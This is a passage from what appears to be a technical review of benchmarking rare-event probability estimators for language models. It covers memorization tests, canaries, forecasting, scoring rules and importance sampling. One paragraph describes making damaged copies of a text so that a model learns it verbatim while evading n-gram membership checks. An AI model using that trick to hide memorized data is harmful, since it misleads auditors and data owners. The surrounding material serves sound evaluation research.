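But the table provides little evidence about the sum over many strings, which is the main difficulty with near copies. The search could keep the exact suffix every time and still miss half of the total probability of its variants. The formula for exact extraction has better support because Hayes's group compared it with real samples for 250 passages.

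The researchers also had the search keep 40 partial continuations instead of 20. On *Winnie-the-Pooh* with Llama 2 70B, this raised the number of extractable passages from 962 to 988 and nearly doubled the running time. Across the three model sizes, the average bound changed by less than 5%. This stability is reassuring, but the check relies on the same search method, which can miss the same scattered, improbable variants whether it keeps 20 partial continuations or 40.

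### Using a lower bound as a reference

A lower bound can show that another estimate is too low, but not that it is too high. If the bound for a passage is 0.01, an estimate of 0.002 is too low by at least a factor of five. An estimate of 0.5 might be far too high, but it is still consistent with the bound. A bound of zero is consistent with any probability, so it can't show that a model is unlikely to repeat a passage.

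Because a probability cannot exceed 1, a lower bound of 0.863 fixes the true value to within a factor of 1.16. Cooper and colleagues also derive an upper bound by adding all the probability that the 800 candidates do not account for, but they describe it as almost always very loose. In practice, the two bounds are close only for events so common that a few hundred samples would measure them well.

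The experiments also test events much more common than the rare ones that matter for large deployments. The one sampled case had a probability of about 0.01, and the counts start at 0.001. The experiments provide no evidence about events at 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, and there is good reason to expect the bound to get worse there. The search works because a few probable strings account for much of the total probability. Suppose instead that a behavior has a probability of 0.001 spread evenly over a million wordings, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹. Even if all 800 candidates were matches, they would add up to 8 × 10⁻⁷, less than a thousandth of the true value. Harmful answers can share a meaning without sharing many words, so their probability is probably spread more like this than like that of near copies of *Gatsby*.

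An exact reference value seems possible for an event made up of many strings if the tolerance is small. Top-k sampling with k = 40 rules out most tokens at every step, so at most 2,001 of the 1.6 million strings within one substitution of a suffix can occur, and their probabilities can all be calculated exactly. With two substitutions, the limit is about two million strings. At the speed of Pythia 1B, eight hours would be enough for a thousand passages with one substitution, or for a single passage with two. The results would include both very small and large probabilities, and they would test the part of the search that the comparison with exact copies leaves out. Cooper and colleagues did not run this test.

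## Confirming the source of a match and controlling how rare it is

An exact probability does not show where a text came from, because a model gives some probability to every string, including newly invented ones. To claim that a model memorized a passage, a tester must also show that the passage, or something very close to it, is in the training data, and that the model gives it a higher probability than similar text from outside that data.

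Whether a test needs this extra evidence depends on what the estimator is supposed to predict.

| Estimate or claim | What it takes to check it |
|---|---|
| Chance of one given text after one prompt | The model's token probabilities |
| Share of outputs that repeat any training text | The training data and a rule for matching |
| Effect of repetition on memorization | A true count of the copies in the training data |
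| Claim that a model memorized a passage | The training data and comparable text from outside it |

Estimating how often a fixed prompt produces a rare output requires only the token probabilities. The regurgitation rate is harder to check because an output counts only if it appears in the training data, so the tester must also search that data. If the search misses copies, the reference rate will be wrong no matter how many outputs the tester examines.

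### Searching the training data

Pythia, OLMo 2 and a few other model families have public training data, so a tester can search it for the text. Under the usual rule, a text counts as a member of the training data if it shares at least one n-gram (a run of n consecutive tokens) with that data. Choosing n is hard because the rule misses a copy of a 50-token passage with one changed comma when n = 50, but counts almost any text that contains "at the end of the day" as a member when n = 5.

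Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, showed how much the rule can miss. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then looked for documents where a model, given the first 25 tokens, produced the next 25 exactly under greedy decoding. They found 151,598 of these 50-token passages for the 1.6-billion-parameter model, deleted them from the data, and retrained the model from scratch. The retrained model still completed about 40% of the passages when they had deleted only exact copies, and about 1% when they had deleted everything that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages.

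To explain why some passages survived, the researchers searched the original data for near copies of a few of them, chosen at random, and found some for every passage they checked. Under the strictest filter, the survivors were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

Someone could also exploit the rule. Liu and colleagues took texts too recent for the models to have seen, including a Google blog post about a quantum chip, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. They replaced tokens at random in some copies and flipped the case of letters in others, so that no n-gram of the chosen length survived. After a little extra training on such copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce a target text word for word, although about half the tokens in each copy were random.

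Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) object in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that text with near copies in the training data is not really absent from it, so completing such text is still memorization. The two groups seem to disagree little about the facts, since Liu's group themselves reported the near copies and aimed their criticism at n-gram definitions. Both papers support searching for near copies as well as exact ones.

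Undercounting can also make a model appear to have memorized text after a single exposure. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) found that 94% of the memorized sequences in their sample for Pythia 6.9B occurred at least once per five million training examples. They read through the other 6% and found that just over half were templates whose variable parts were already in the prompt, and a fifth were variants of other text, with different spacing, punctuation or wording. The rest followed predictable patterns, such as ordered numbers. Either the search had missed copies of a sequence, or a version of the model saved before that sequence came up in training could already produce it.

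### Comparing with text the model has not seen

Finding a passage in the training data still doesn't prove memorization, because a good model can predict some ordinary sentences without having seen them. The earlier study of books dealt with this by checking a few new books and then choosing a cautious threshold of 0.001. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal test:

1. Collect N control passages of the same kind and length as the passages under test, but from after the end of the model's training data.
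2. Compute the probability of every passage in the same way.
3. Choose an acceptable rate of false positives, α, and let K be α(N + 1), rounded down.
4. Take the K-th highest control probability as the threshold, and call a passage memorized only if its probability is higher.

If a passage was not in the training data and is comparable to the N controls, it is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in a ranking of all the probabilities. Its chance of exceeding the threshold is therefore at most K/(N + 1). With 5,000 controls and α = 0.1%, K is 5. This bound applies to each passage separately, so testing 5,000 passages that the model never saw would still produce about five false claims.

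The test on OLMo 2 32B used Wikipedia entries from before and after the end of the model's training data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold was 0.95 for 10-token suffixes and 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ for 50-token ones. Greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the 10-token suffixes from the training data, but also about 1.8% of those from outside it, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. With 50-token suffixes, it reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and only one control passage, which turned out to overlap with the training data.

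For books, researchers paired a title that Llama 3.1 70B had seen in training with a newer one by the same author. They removed quotations of older text from the newer book, then used the highest probability the model gave any remaining passage as the threshold. The thresholds for four pairs were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, far below 0.001. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but practically none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*. These thresholds don't guarantee a false-positive rate, because overlapping passages from one book are not independent draws from a population.

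Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a passage extractable only if it passes the comparison and a user could realistically obtain it. With 100,000 tries per prompt, the passages that a user would have at least a 95% chance of getting cover only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Another 56% of the book counts as memorized but is too improbable to extract by sampling. This 56% is the most useful part for testing estimators because it contains passages with known probabilities from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻²¹.

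If some of the controls were in the training data, the threshold will usually be too high and the test will miss memorized passages. If the controls are harder to predict than the passages under test, the threshold will be too low, and the true false-positive rate may exceed the reported rate.

### Trying unrelated prefixes

Another way to look for memorization is to keep the suffix and change the prefix. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, reason that a model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" simply because the name is common. If s is the suffix and p its true prefix, they require that

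Pr(s | p) > m and Pr(s | p) / Pr(s) > n,

where Pr(s) is the average probability of the suffix after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. They set m at 0.01 for four-token suffixes and 0.0001 for 50-token ones. For n they used the average ratio among texts that are easy to predict, calculated separately for each model.

With the largest Llama and OPT models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that had a high enough Pr(s | p) failed the second condition. Four-token names of people, places and organizations failed most often. But about 40% failed even in a public set of 50-token suffixes, each of which appears with its prefix only once in the Pile.

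The two tests measure different things, which is why this result seems to conflict with the Wikipedia result, where long matches were almost always a sign of memorization. For example, a software license that appears thousands of times in the training data may be likely after many prefixes because the model memorized it. It would pass a comparison with unseen text but fail the test with unrelated prefixes. Failing the second test therefore shows only that the suffix isn't tied to one prefix, not that the model didn't memorize it.

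A direct check gives the method some support. For 50 short sequences from Wikipedia, the researchers trained small models with and without each sequence and measured how much its presence raised the suffix's probability. On logarithmic scales, this increase had a correlation of 0.71 with their ratio, which is high enough to rank passages roughly but not to judge individual passages with confidence.

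The method also has a rare-event problem of its own. The researchers estimate Pr(s) from 5,000 random prefixes, and they prove only that the estimate's standard deviation is below about 0.007, a bound 70 times the minimum probability they require for a 50-token suffix. If one prefix in 100,000 leads to the suffix, a sample of 5,000 has a 95% chance of including no such prefix. The estimate of Pr(s) will then usually be too low, making the suffix look more closely tied to its prefix than it is.

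### Adding text before the prefix

Most extraction tests give the model only a prefix, whereas real prompts often include instructions or retrieved documents. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested 50,000 web passages from the Pile on three models trained to follow instructions, each with seven or eight billion parameters. They scored every 32-token suffix after the prefix alone, after a related document and the prefix, and after an unrelated document and the prefix. A suffix counted as extractable if its probability was above about one in nine million (a natural logarithm of −16).

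Many passages were extractable in all three conditions, and the overlap grew as the prefix lengthened from 32 to 128 tokens. Adding a document in front made some passages newly extractable, but it pushed a larger number below the threshold. Nearly all the passages that crossed the threshold were already close to it.

In this study, a passage whose probability fell from 0.5 to 10⁻⁶ would still count as extractable, although a user would need about a million tries instead of two. Anyone who uses such passages to test an estimator should therefore recompute the reference probability for the full prompt, including the added text. This takes one more pass of the model and doesn't depend on where the passage came from. That independence matters for Llama 3, one of the three models, because Meta has not published its training data and a passage's presence in the Pile does not prove that the model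 was trained on it.

### Choosing how rare the event is

The easiest way to get events of a chosen rarity is to compute p_z for many passages and keep the suitable ones. The tester can also get several known probabilities from one passage by changing the length of its prefix or suffix. A longer prefix usually raises p_z. Cutting tokens off the end of the suffix never lowers it, because p_z is a product of token probabilities, each at most 1. For example, if each token has a probability of 0.7, p_z is 2 × 10⁻⁸ for a 50-token suffix and 8 × 10⁻⁴ for its first 20 tokens.

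This is enough for testing an estimator of p_z, but it doesn't explain why one passage is more likely than another. In natural data, a sentence that occurs often may also be simple, and either property could make it easy to reproduce. Researchers separate the two effects by planting text in the training data. An artificial text planted a known number of times is called a canary.

Huang and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia models from saved checkpoints, adding ordinary web texts written after the Pile was collected and shuffled versions of those texts. They also trained matching models without the new texts. A single exposure had little effect. Even at the peak, shortly afterward, Pythia 6.9B could repeat only about 12 tokens of an ordinary text and five of a shuffled one. With more repetition, models resumed from later checkpoints memorized longer stretches than those resumed from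 earlier ones. The model with 2.8 billion parameters also memorized more after 20 exposures than the one with 160 million did after 40.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models from scratch on data containing planted text. They trained the main models, which have one billion or eight billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and each model with planted text has a matching model trained without it. They planted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions, and randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed 7,540 documents that matched the planted items, to keep the counts accurate. The planted copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller dataset in total.

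The models show how several factors affect memorization:

- More copies make an item easier to recall, and the larger model needs fewer of them.
- The same number of copies has less effect in a larger dataset. With 500 billion training tokens, memorization rose more slowly with repetition than with 100 billion.
- Timing matters a great deal. When all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the final model did not retain them. When they came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model that saw them throughout.

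For Wikipedia passages, the eight-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset gave a measurably higher probability to text it had seen four times, but exact reproduction did not rise noticeably until it had seen the text 16 times. Between 4 and 16 copies, memorization changes the probabilities but does not yet produce many exact reproductions, so this range should contain plenty of rare events. Wei and colleagues did not publish p_z for these passages, but anyone can compute it from the public weights and planted texts.

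However, the number of copies doesn't precisely control how rare a match is. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted secrets in the data used for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model. When the secret was part of the input during training, a model could learn to copy it from the input but fail to recall it when it was absent, even after extensive repetition. Recall could become reliable when the model had to predict the secret from the surrounding text. The results also depended on when a canary appeared in training and which other canaries were planted with it. A tester should therefore use repetition to produce a spread of probabilities, then measure each one.

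### Forecasting what a larger model will memorize

Known answers also let researchers check forecasts about models that do not exist yet. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*. They imagined an engineer who is about to train a large model on data that includes some sensitive passages, and asked whether the engineer could use a smaller model, or a partly trained version of the large one, to predict which passages the finished model would memorize.

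The Pythia models suited the question because they all saw the same data in the same order. The researchers gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and called the sequence memorized if greedy decoding reproduced the next 32 exactly. They predicted that Pythia 12B would memorize whatever a model trained with less compute had memorized. They then compared these predictions with what the fully trained Pythia 12B had memorized, which was 1.62% of all sequences.

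Precision is the share of the sequences forecast to be memorized that the finished model did memorize. Recall is the share of the finished model's memorized sequences that the forecast included. In the table, "cost" is a rough share of the computation needed to train Pythia 12B, based on the paper's rule that computation is proportional to parameters times training tokens.

| Source of the forecast | Cost | Precision | Recall |
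|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| Pythia 160M | 1% | 94.8% | 28.9% |
| Pythia 410M | 3% | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| Pythia 1B | 8% | 93.1% | 51.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 12% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 23% | 90.9% | 65.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| Pythia 12B, partly trained | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| Pythia 12B, partly trained | 30% | 91.5% | 57.5% |
| Pythia 12B, partly trained | 45% | 91.3% | 64.1% |
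| Pythia 12B, partly trained | 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| Pythia 12B, partly trained | 72% | 91.6% | 80.9% |
| Pythia 12B, partly trained | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

The forecasts were good at identifying some of the passages that the large model would memorize, but they missed many others. Those from Pythia 1.4B missed nearly half. Recall matters more to the engineer, because a false alarm wastes a cheap model, while a miss could mean training an expensive one that leaks private data. Biderman and colleagues therefore advised against relying on small models to forecast memorization. At 58% of the compute needed to train the large model fully, a smaller, fully trained model had a recall of 79.5%, compared with 71.1% for the partly trained large model.

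Much of the low recall follows from the yes-or-no forecast. The precision and recall for Pythia 70M imply that it memorized only about a fifth as many sequences as Pythia 12B, so its recall could not have exceeded 21% even if every forecast had been correct. A graded forecast might raise recall. For example, it could flag sequences that the small model cannot yet reproduce but gives an unusually high probability. That would lower precision, which the engineer might well accept.

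The general pattern held when the researchers required twice as many matching tokens, which lowered recall to between 14.0% and 77.5%. It also held when they used models trained on data with duplicates removed. An earlier draft reported much higher recall for partly trained models because of an error in the analysis code, which the final paper corrects.

Later work gives some support to graded forecasts. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, tried to separate 64 sequences that Pythia 1B eventually memorized from 64 that it did not. About 7% of the way through training, they could classify 84.4% of the sequences correctly from the average log-probability of each sequence's tokens alone. Adding measures of how training updates affected each sequence raised accuracy to 90.6%.

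These accuracies are not comparable with the earlier recall figures. Half of the 128 sequences were memorized, whereas Pythia 1B memorized just under 1% of its training data, judging by figures from Biderman's group. If the classifier made errors equally often on memorized and non-memorized sequences, only about 8% of the sequences it flagged as memorized in the full dataset would actually be memorized. The new measures also require too much compute to use on a whole training set, as the researchers acknowledge.

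Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the sequences they had drawn from the 2023 list of memorized text, probably because of small numerical differences between computers and software. A tiny change in the scores can alter one greedy choice and make the model fail to reproduce a memorized sequence. The same change would barely affect p_z, which is another reason to prefer it as a reference.

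*A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reported about 80% accuracy in predicting which tokens a model had memorized, but the predictor used that model's internal states, so engineers could not use it before training. The *Hubble* results also complicate one of Biderman and colleagues' original suggestions, which was to move sensitive passages to the start of training so that an early checkpoint would reveal whether the model was memorizing them. If models forget text they see only early on, moving the passages would itself change whether the final model memorizes them. *Position* (2026), a later paper led by Biderman, still lists predicting memorization as an open problem.

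## How to score an estimate of a very small probability

A tester who knows the true probability p still has to decide how to score an estimate q. The most common measure is squared error, (q − p)². If p is 10⁻⁸, an estimate of zero gets a nearly perfect squared error of 10⁻¹⁶, even though it implies that the event never happens. An estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ is far more useful, but its squared error is four times as large.

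When squared error is averaged over many events, the result depends almost entirely on the most common ones. A 10% error on an event with a probability of 0.1 adds 10⁻⁴ to the total squared error, as much as estimating zero for a trillion events that each have a probability of 10⁻⁸.

### Relative error favors low guesses

An obvious remedy is to divide the error by p. The squared relative error, (q/p − 1)², puts common and rare events on the same scale, but it can penalize overestimates far more than underestimates. Yang and colleagues point out that estimates of 10 and 100 times the true probability give errors of 81 and 9,801, while an underestimate gives an error of at most 1, reached when the estimate is zero.

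Mean squared relative error was badly misleading in one comparison. The event with the worst estimates was the appearance of the token "TheNitrome", which had a probability near 10⁻¹⁰. Its estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet by this measure they showed the largest improvement over direct sampling. This can happen because direct sampling with 128 outputs almost always returns zero for such an event, but a single hit would give an estimate about 78 million times too high. Direct sampling's expected squared relative error is therefore about 78 million, while always estimating zero would give an error of 1.

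The measure is also hard to determine by experiment. If most of the expected error comes from very rare, very large overestimates, a few hundred repeated runs may include none of them, making the estimator look much better than it is.

Forecasters have had the same problem. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and forecast the correct average each day, while a "pessimist" always guessed 0.05. The statistician's mean absolute percentage error was about 18 times the pessimist's.

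### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected loss by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸. The forecaster's probability that the event occurs on the next run is then the average, 5.05 × 10⁻⁷, so this is the best number to report under a proper rule.

| Loss | Best report |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 5.05 × 10⁻⁷ |
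| Squared relative error | 1.01 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Squared log error | 10⁻⁷ |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 5.05 × 10⁻⁷ |

The second row follows from a general result by Gneiting. If the squared error is multiplied by a weight w(p), the best report is E[p·w(p)] / E[w(p)], where E is the average over the forecaster's beliefs. Squared relative error has the weight 1/p², which puts the best report just above the lower value.

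Log error, |log₁₀(q/p)|, is the number of orders of magnitude between the estimate and the truth. It is easy to interpret and penalizes tenfold overestimates and underestimates equally. But it isn't a proper scoring rule, and in this example a forecaster would minimize the expected squared log error by reporting about a fifth of the honest answer.

### The Itakura–Saito loss

Wu and Hilton wanted a proper rule that also depends only on the ratio of p to q, so that errors at 10⁻⁹ count as much as errors at 10⁻⁵. They chose the Itakura–Saito loss, which comes from telephony research in the 1960s:

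p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero when q equals p. For a tenfold overestimate, p/q is 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 + 2.30 − 1, or about 1.40. For a tenfold underestimate, p/q is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.30 − 1, or about 6.70. The gap widens quickly with larger errors. The loss is 3.62 for a hundredfold overestimate and 94.4 for a hundredfold underestimate.

Heavier penalties for underestimates suit safety work, where a low estimate gives false reassurance. A tester who wants a smooth proper loss that depends only on the ratio of p to q also has to accept them. Gneiting describes a family containing every smooth proper loss for positive quantities that is multiplied by a fixed power of c when p and q are both multiplied by c. Up to a constant factor, the Itakura–Saito loss is the only one that stays unchanged, and it penalizes underestimates more heavily.

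### Zeros and the affine correction

If the estimate q is zero, p/q is infinite, and a single such estimate makes the average loss infinite. This is a problem in practice because methods that search for examples of a rare event often find none and return zero.

Wu and Hilton dealt with it by replacing each estimate x with

a·x^c + b.

They called this an affine fit because a·x^c is a straight line on logarithmic scales. The constant b sets a minimum, so an estimate of zero becomes b. For each method and each type of prompt, they chose the a, b and c that gave the lowest Itakura–Saito loss on up to 256 target tokens with known probabilities. To limit overfitting, they scored each token using values fitted to the other tokens.

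The correction fixes much more than zeros. If a method's estimates are always ten times too high, setting a to 0.1 makes them perfect. The correction would even turn a method that always returned zero into the best constant guess, which had an average loss between 2.49 and 2.62 on the three models tested, compared with 1.37 to 1.65 for the best real methods. Leaving out one token at a time doesn't prevent this, because the other answers still reveal the typical size of the probabilities and the method's usual bias.

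Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by squared log error, after refitting, and got the same ranking. This is some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of loss, but it could still depend on the correction, since both comparisons used it.

### A loss with adjustable penalties

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu proposed the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which stays finite at zero and so needs no correction. For one event, it is

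∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to q.

The integral runs from the true probability to the estimate and adds up the distance from the truth at each point, with more weight on points close to zero. This penalizes an underestimate more than an overestimate of the same size. Multiplying the result by p^(α−2) makes the penalty for a given relative error about the same however small the true probability is.

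The parameter α sets the asymmetry. These are the costs of tenfold errors when ε is negligible:

| α | Tenfold overestimate | Tenfold underestimate | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.5 | 0.405 | Half the squared relative error |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | Symmetric |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 | Itakura–Saito loss |
| 3 | 0.405 | 40.5 | Mirror image of α = 0 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for neutral comparisons, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing products, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk.

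The shift ε keeps the penalty for an estimate of zero finite. As a rule of thumb, the researchers set ε to 1% of the smallest true probability divided by the largest error factor of interest. With α = 2 and their ε of 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, the penalty for a zero is still about 3,000 when p is 10⁻⁹ and about 30 million when p is 10⁻⁵. A few zeros can therefore determine the average loss, and their penalty depends on the arbitrary choice of ε. When the researchers varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the losses of methods that often return zero changed steeply, but the ranking of the leading methods mostly stayed the same.

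An optional third parameter, γ, gives extra weight to the rarest events by multiplying each loss by p^(−γ). Parulekar and Liu argue that such weights give no incentive to misreport, because they don't depend on the estimate. This is true if the forecaster knows p, but by Gneiting's formula the weights change the best report for a forecaster who is unsure. The forecaster who is torn between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ should report 10⁻⁷ when α is 1.5 and γ is 0, but only 2 × 10⁻⁸ when α is 2 and γ is 1. Emphasizing the rarest events in this way therefore favors low estimates. The weighted loss is proper only if γ equals α − 2, which makes the total weight constant.

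### How the ranking reverses

Parulekar and Liu used the loss to compare two estimators on Wu and Hilton's task. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), an existing method, tends to overestimate. Their own splitting method, GA-AMLS, is less biased but sometimes far too low. These are the average losses:

| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.87 | 670 |
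| 2 layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS scores best under the symmetric loss, though only narrowly on the two-layer model. On the same estimates, QLD scores best by a wide margin when the loss penalizes underestimates more. When α is 1.5, a thousandfold error in either direction gives a loss of about 59. When α is 2, a thousandfold overestimate gives a loss of about 6 and a thousandfold underestimate about 992, so a few very low estimates can decide which method scores best.

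A biased estimator can score better than an unbiased one under a proper scoring rule. Such a rule guarantees that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but the raw output of a noisy algorithm is not a belief. Suppose an estimator returns 0.1p half the time and 1.9p the other half, where p is the true probability. It is correct on average, and its mean Itakura–Saito loss is 3.43. Multiplying all its estimates by 5.26 lowers the loss to 0.83, although they are then more than five times too high on average. A low Itakura–Saito loss is therefore no evidence that an estimator is unbiased.

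The affine correction can also reverse a ranking. On the four-layer model, Wu and Hilton's corrected scores, where lower is better, were 1.48 for their better importance sampling method and 2.16 for QLD. In Parulekar and Liu's uncorrected scores, QLD does better than importance sampling, with 857 against about 279,000 when α is 2 and 47 against 380 when α is 1.5. Parulekar and Liu had fixed a bug that made QLD perform worse, but most of the change must come from the importance sampler's estimates of zero, which the correction had hidden.

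The ranking of the methods also depends on how rare the events are. On the same model with α = 1.5, GA-AMLS scored 18.6 and QLD 95.3 on events with probabilities of roughly 1 to 5 in a billion. On events with probabilities above about 5 in 10 million, GA-AMLS scored 30.7 and QLD 9.9. An average over all events therefore depends partly on how many events of each rarity the tester included.

### The spread of repeated runs

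Parulekar and Liu's main comparison used one estimate per event, which gives little information about how much a method's estimates vary between runs. Yang and colleagues proposed a measure for this, the quantile log error, in September 2026. The tester repeats the estimate many times for one event, calculates |log₁₀(q/p)| for each run, where q is the estimate and p is the true probability, and takes the 95th percentile. A value of 1 means 95% of the runs came within a factor of ten of the true probability. A zero estimate counts as an infinite error, so the score is infinite if more than 5% of the runs return zero.

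A tester can also use the measure to compare methods by how many outputs each needs to reach a given score. For an event with probability p, direct sampling needs about 3/p outputs to reach a score of 1, because that many outputs give a 95% chance of at least one hit. Yang and colleagues put the number at 28,999 for one event with a probability of 1.03 × 10⁻⁴.

The score's main weakness is that it leaves out the worst 5% of runs. A method whose estimates are a thousand times too low in 4% of runs could still score well, which would be worrying in a safety test. The score also doesn't show whether the estimates are mostly too high or too low.

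### A protocol for memorized passages

Because p_z is exact and cheap to compute, a tester can score the same estimator in several ways and at many levels of rarity. A reasonable protocol would be:

1. Divide the passages into a calibration set and a test set before running any estimator. Keep all passages from one book or document in the same set, because overlapping passages share most of their tokens, and remove near copies that appear in both sets.
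2. Compute p_z at temperature 1 without top-k, so that no true value is zero. Sort the test passages into tenfold bands, for example from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻⁹, with the same number in each.
3. Choose all settings on the calibration set. Wu and Hilton tuned their methods on events between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which users can measure by direct sampling, and Parulekar and Liu did the same. With memorized text the tester could tune on rarer events too, but keeping to this range shows whether settings chosen on common events also work on rare ones.
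4. Give every estimator the same computing budget, including any training it needs, and run it at least 100 times on each test passage.
5. For each band, report the share of zeros, the median of log₁₀(q/p) with its sign, the quantile log error, and the average Shifted-Power Bregman loss with α = 2, γ = 0 and an ε fixed in advance. A zero counts as minus infinity in the median.
6. Keep every zero. Dropping zeros flatters the methods that fail most often, and replacing them with a value fitted to the test answers hides the failure. If a method returns an upper limit along with a zero, check how often p_z is below that limit.
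7. Report the uncorrected scores first. If a method uses an affine correction, fit a, b and c on the calibration set, freeze them, and report the corrected scores separately.

Someone with access to the model's probabilities could use such a correction, because they can calculate p_z for their own calibration passages. This partly answers Parulekar and Liu's objection that users lack the true values, provided a method's bias on memorized text is similar to its bias on the behavior of interest.

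The correction has to be a single fit across all rarities, because a separate fit for each band would reveal roughly what the answer is. If probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within a tenfold band, the best constant guess has an Itakura–Saito loss of only 0.21, far below the losses of Wu and Hilton's best methods over their full range. The fair baseline is one constant fitted to the whole calibration set, and an estimator that can't beat it provides no useful information about individual passages.

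## Estimating rare outputs from a fixed prompt

The extraction probability p_z is the probability of one particular output after one fixed prompt. Several recent methods estimate similar probabilities that can't be computed exactly, such as the probability of a harmful answer to a given question. Most use either importance sampling or splitting. Importance sampling changes the model so that the event happens more often, then corrects the estimate for that change. Splitting leaves the model unchanged but uses more of the computation on partial outputs that seem likely to lead to the event.

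### Importance sampling

Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives to an output y, and let Φ(y) be 1 if y shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of the behavior is

μ = ∑ p(y) Φ(y),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Now take a second model, the proposal, which gives y the probability q(y). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

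μ = ∑ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × Φ(y).

The right-hand side is an average over the proposal's outputs. A tester can therefore draw N outputs from the proposal, add up the weights p(y)/q(y) of those that show the behavior, and divide by N. Suppose the original model writes a certain sentence once in 1,000 outputs and the proposal writes it half the time. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the sentence appears in 51 of 100 draws, the estimate is 51 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.00102.

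The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every output that counts toward μ. Its variance depends on the proposal. The ideal proposal would produce only outputs that show the behavior, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal μ, and a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing μ, but it is the target to aim for.

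Yang and colleagues split the variance into two parts, which together give a relative standard error of

√((1 − r + χ²) / (rN)).

Here r is the chance that a draw from the proposal shows the behavior. Among outputs that show the behavior, the chi-square divergence χ² measures how far the proposal's proportions depart from the original model's, and is zero when they match. With r = 0.5 and χ² = 0, 100 draws give an error of 10% however rare the behavior is in the original model. Direct sampling is the special case in which r = μ and χ² = 0.

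### How the weights go wrong

A model writes one token at a time, so the weight of an output is a product of ratios, one for each token:

w(y) = ∏ p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}) / q(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

Small differences in token probabilities compound over the length of an output. If the proposal gives each token of a 50-token output 10% more probability than the original model does, the weight is 1.1⁻⁵⁰, or 0.0085. If it gives each token 10% less, the weight is 0.9⁻⁵⁰, or 194, so one such output counts as much as about 23,000 of the first kind. Real answers are often hundreds of tokens long, which makes the weights even harder to control.

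A worse problem arises when the proposal rarely produces some of the outputs that count as the event. Suppose an event has a probability of 10⁻⁶, half of it from outputs of type A and half from type B. The proposal produces type A half the time but type B only once in 100,000 draws. Each type A output has a weight of 10⁻⁶, and each type B output has a weight of 0.05. In 99% of runs with 1,000 draws, no type B output appears and the estimate is near 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value. In the other 1%, a single type B output usually raises the estimate to about 50 times the true value. The average over all runs is correct, but a tester who does only one run will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low.

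That run would show no sign of the problem. It contains about 500 events, all with the same weight, and repeating it would usually give nearly the same answer. If the proposal could not produce type B at all, every run's estimate would be too low, and more draws would not correct this.

### A shifted copy of the model

Angell and colleagues make their proposal from the model under test by shifting its internal activations toward the unwanted behavior. A stronger shift produces the behavior more often but also moves the proposal further from the original model, which makes the weights more uneven. To limit this, they can blend the proposal's token probabilities with the original model's, so the proposal can still produce any text the original can. They can also switch to the original model after the first few tokens. Every ratio is 1 from then on, so the weight stops changing. They chose the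 shift strength, the blend and the switching point using 10% of their test questions, then used a single proposal for all the questions.

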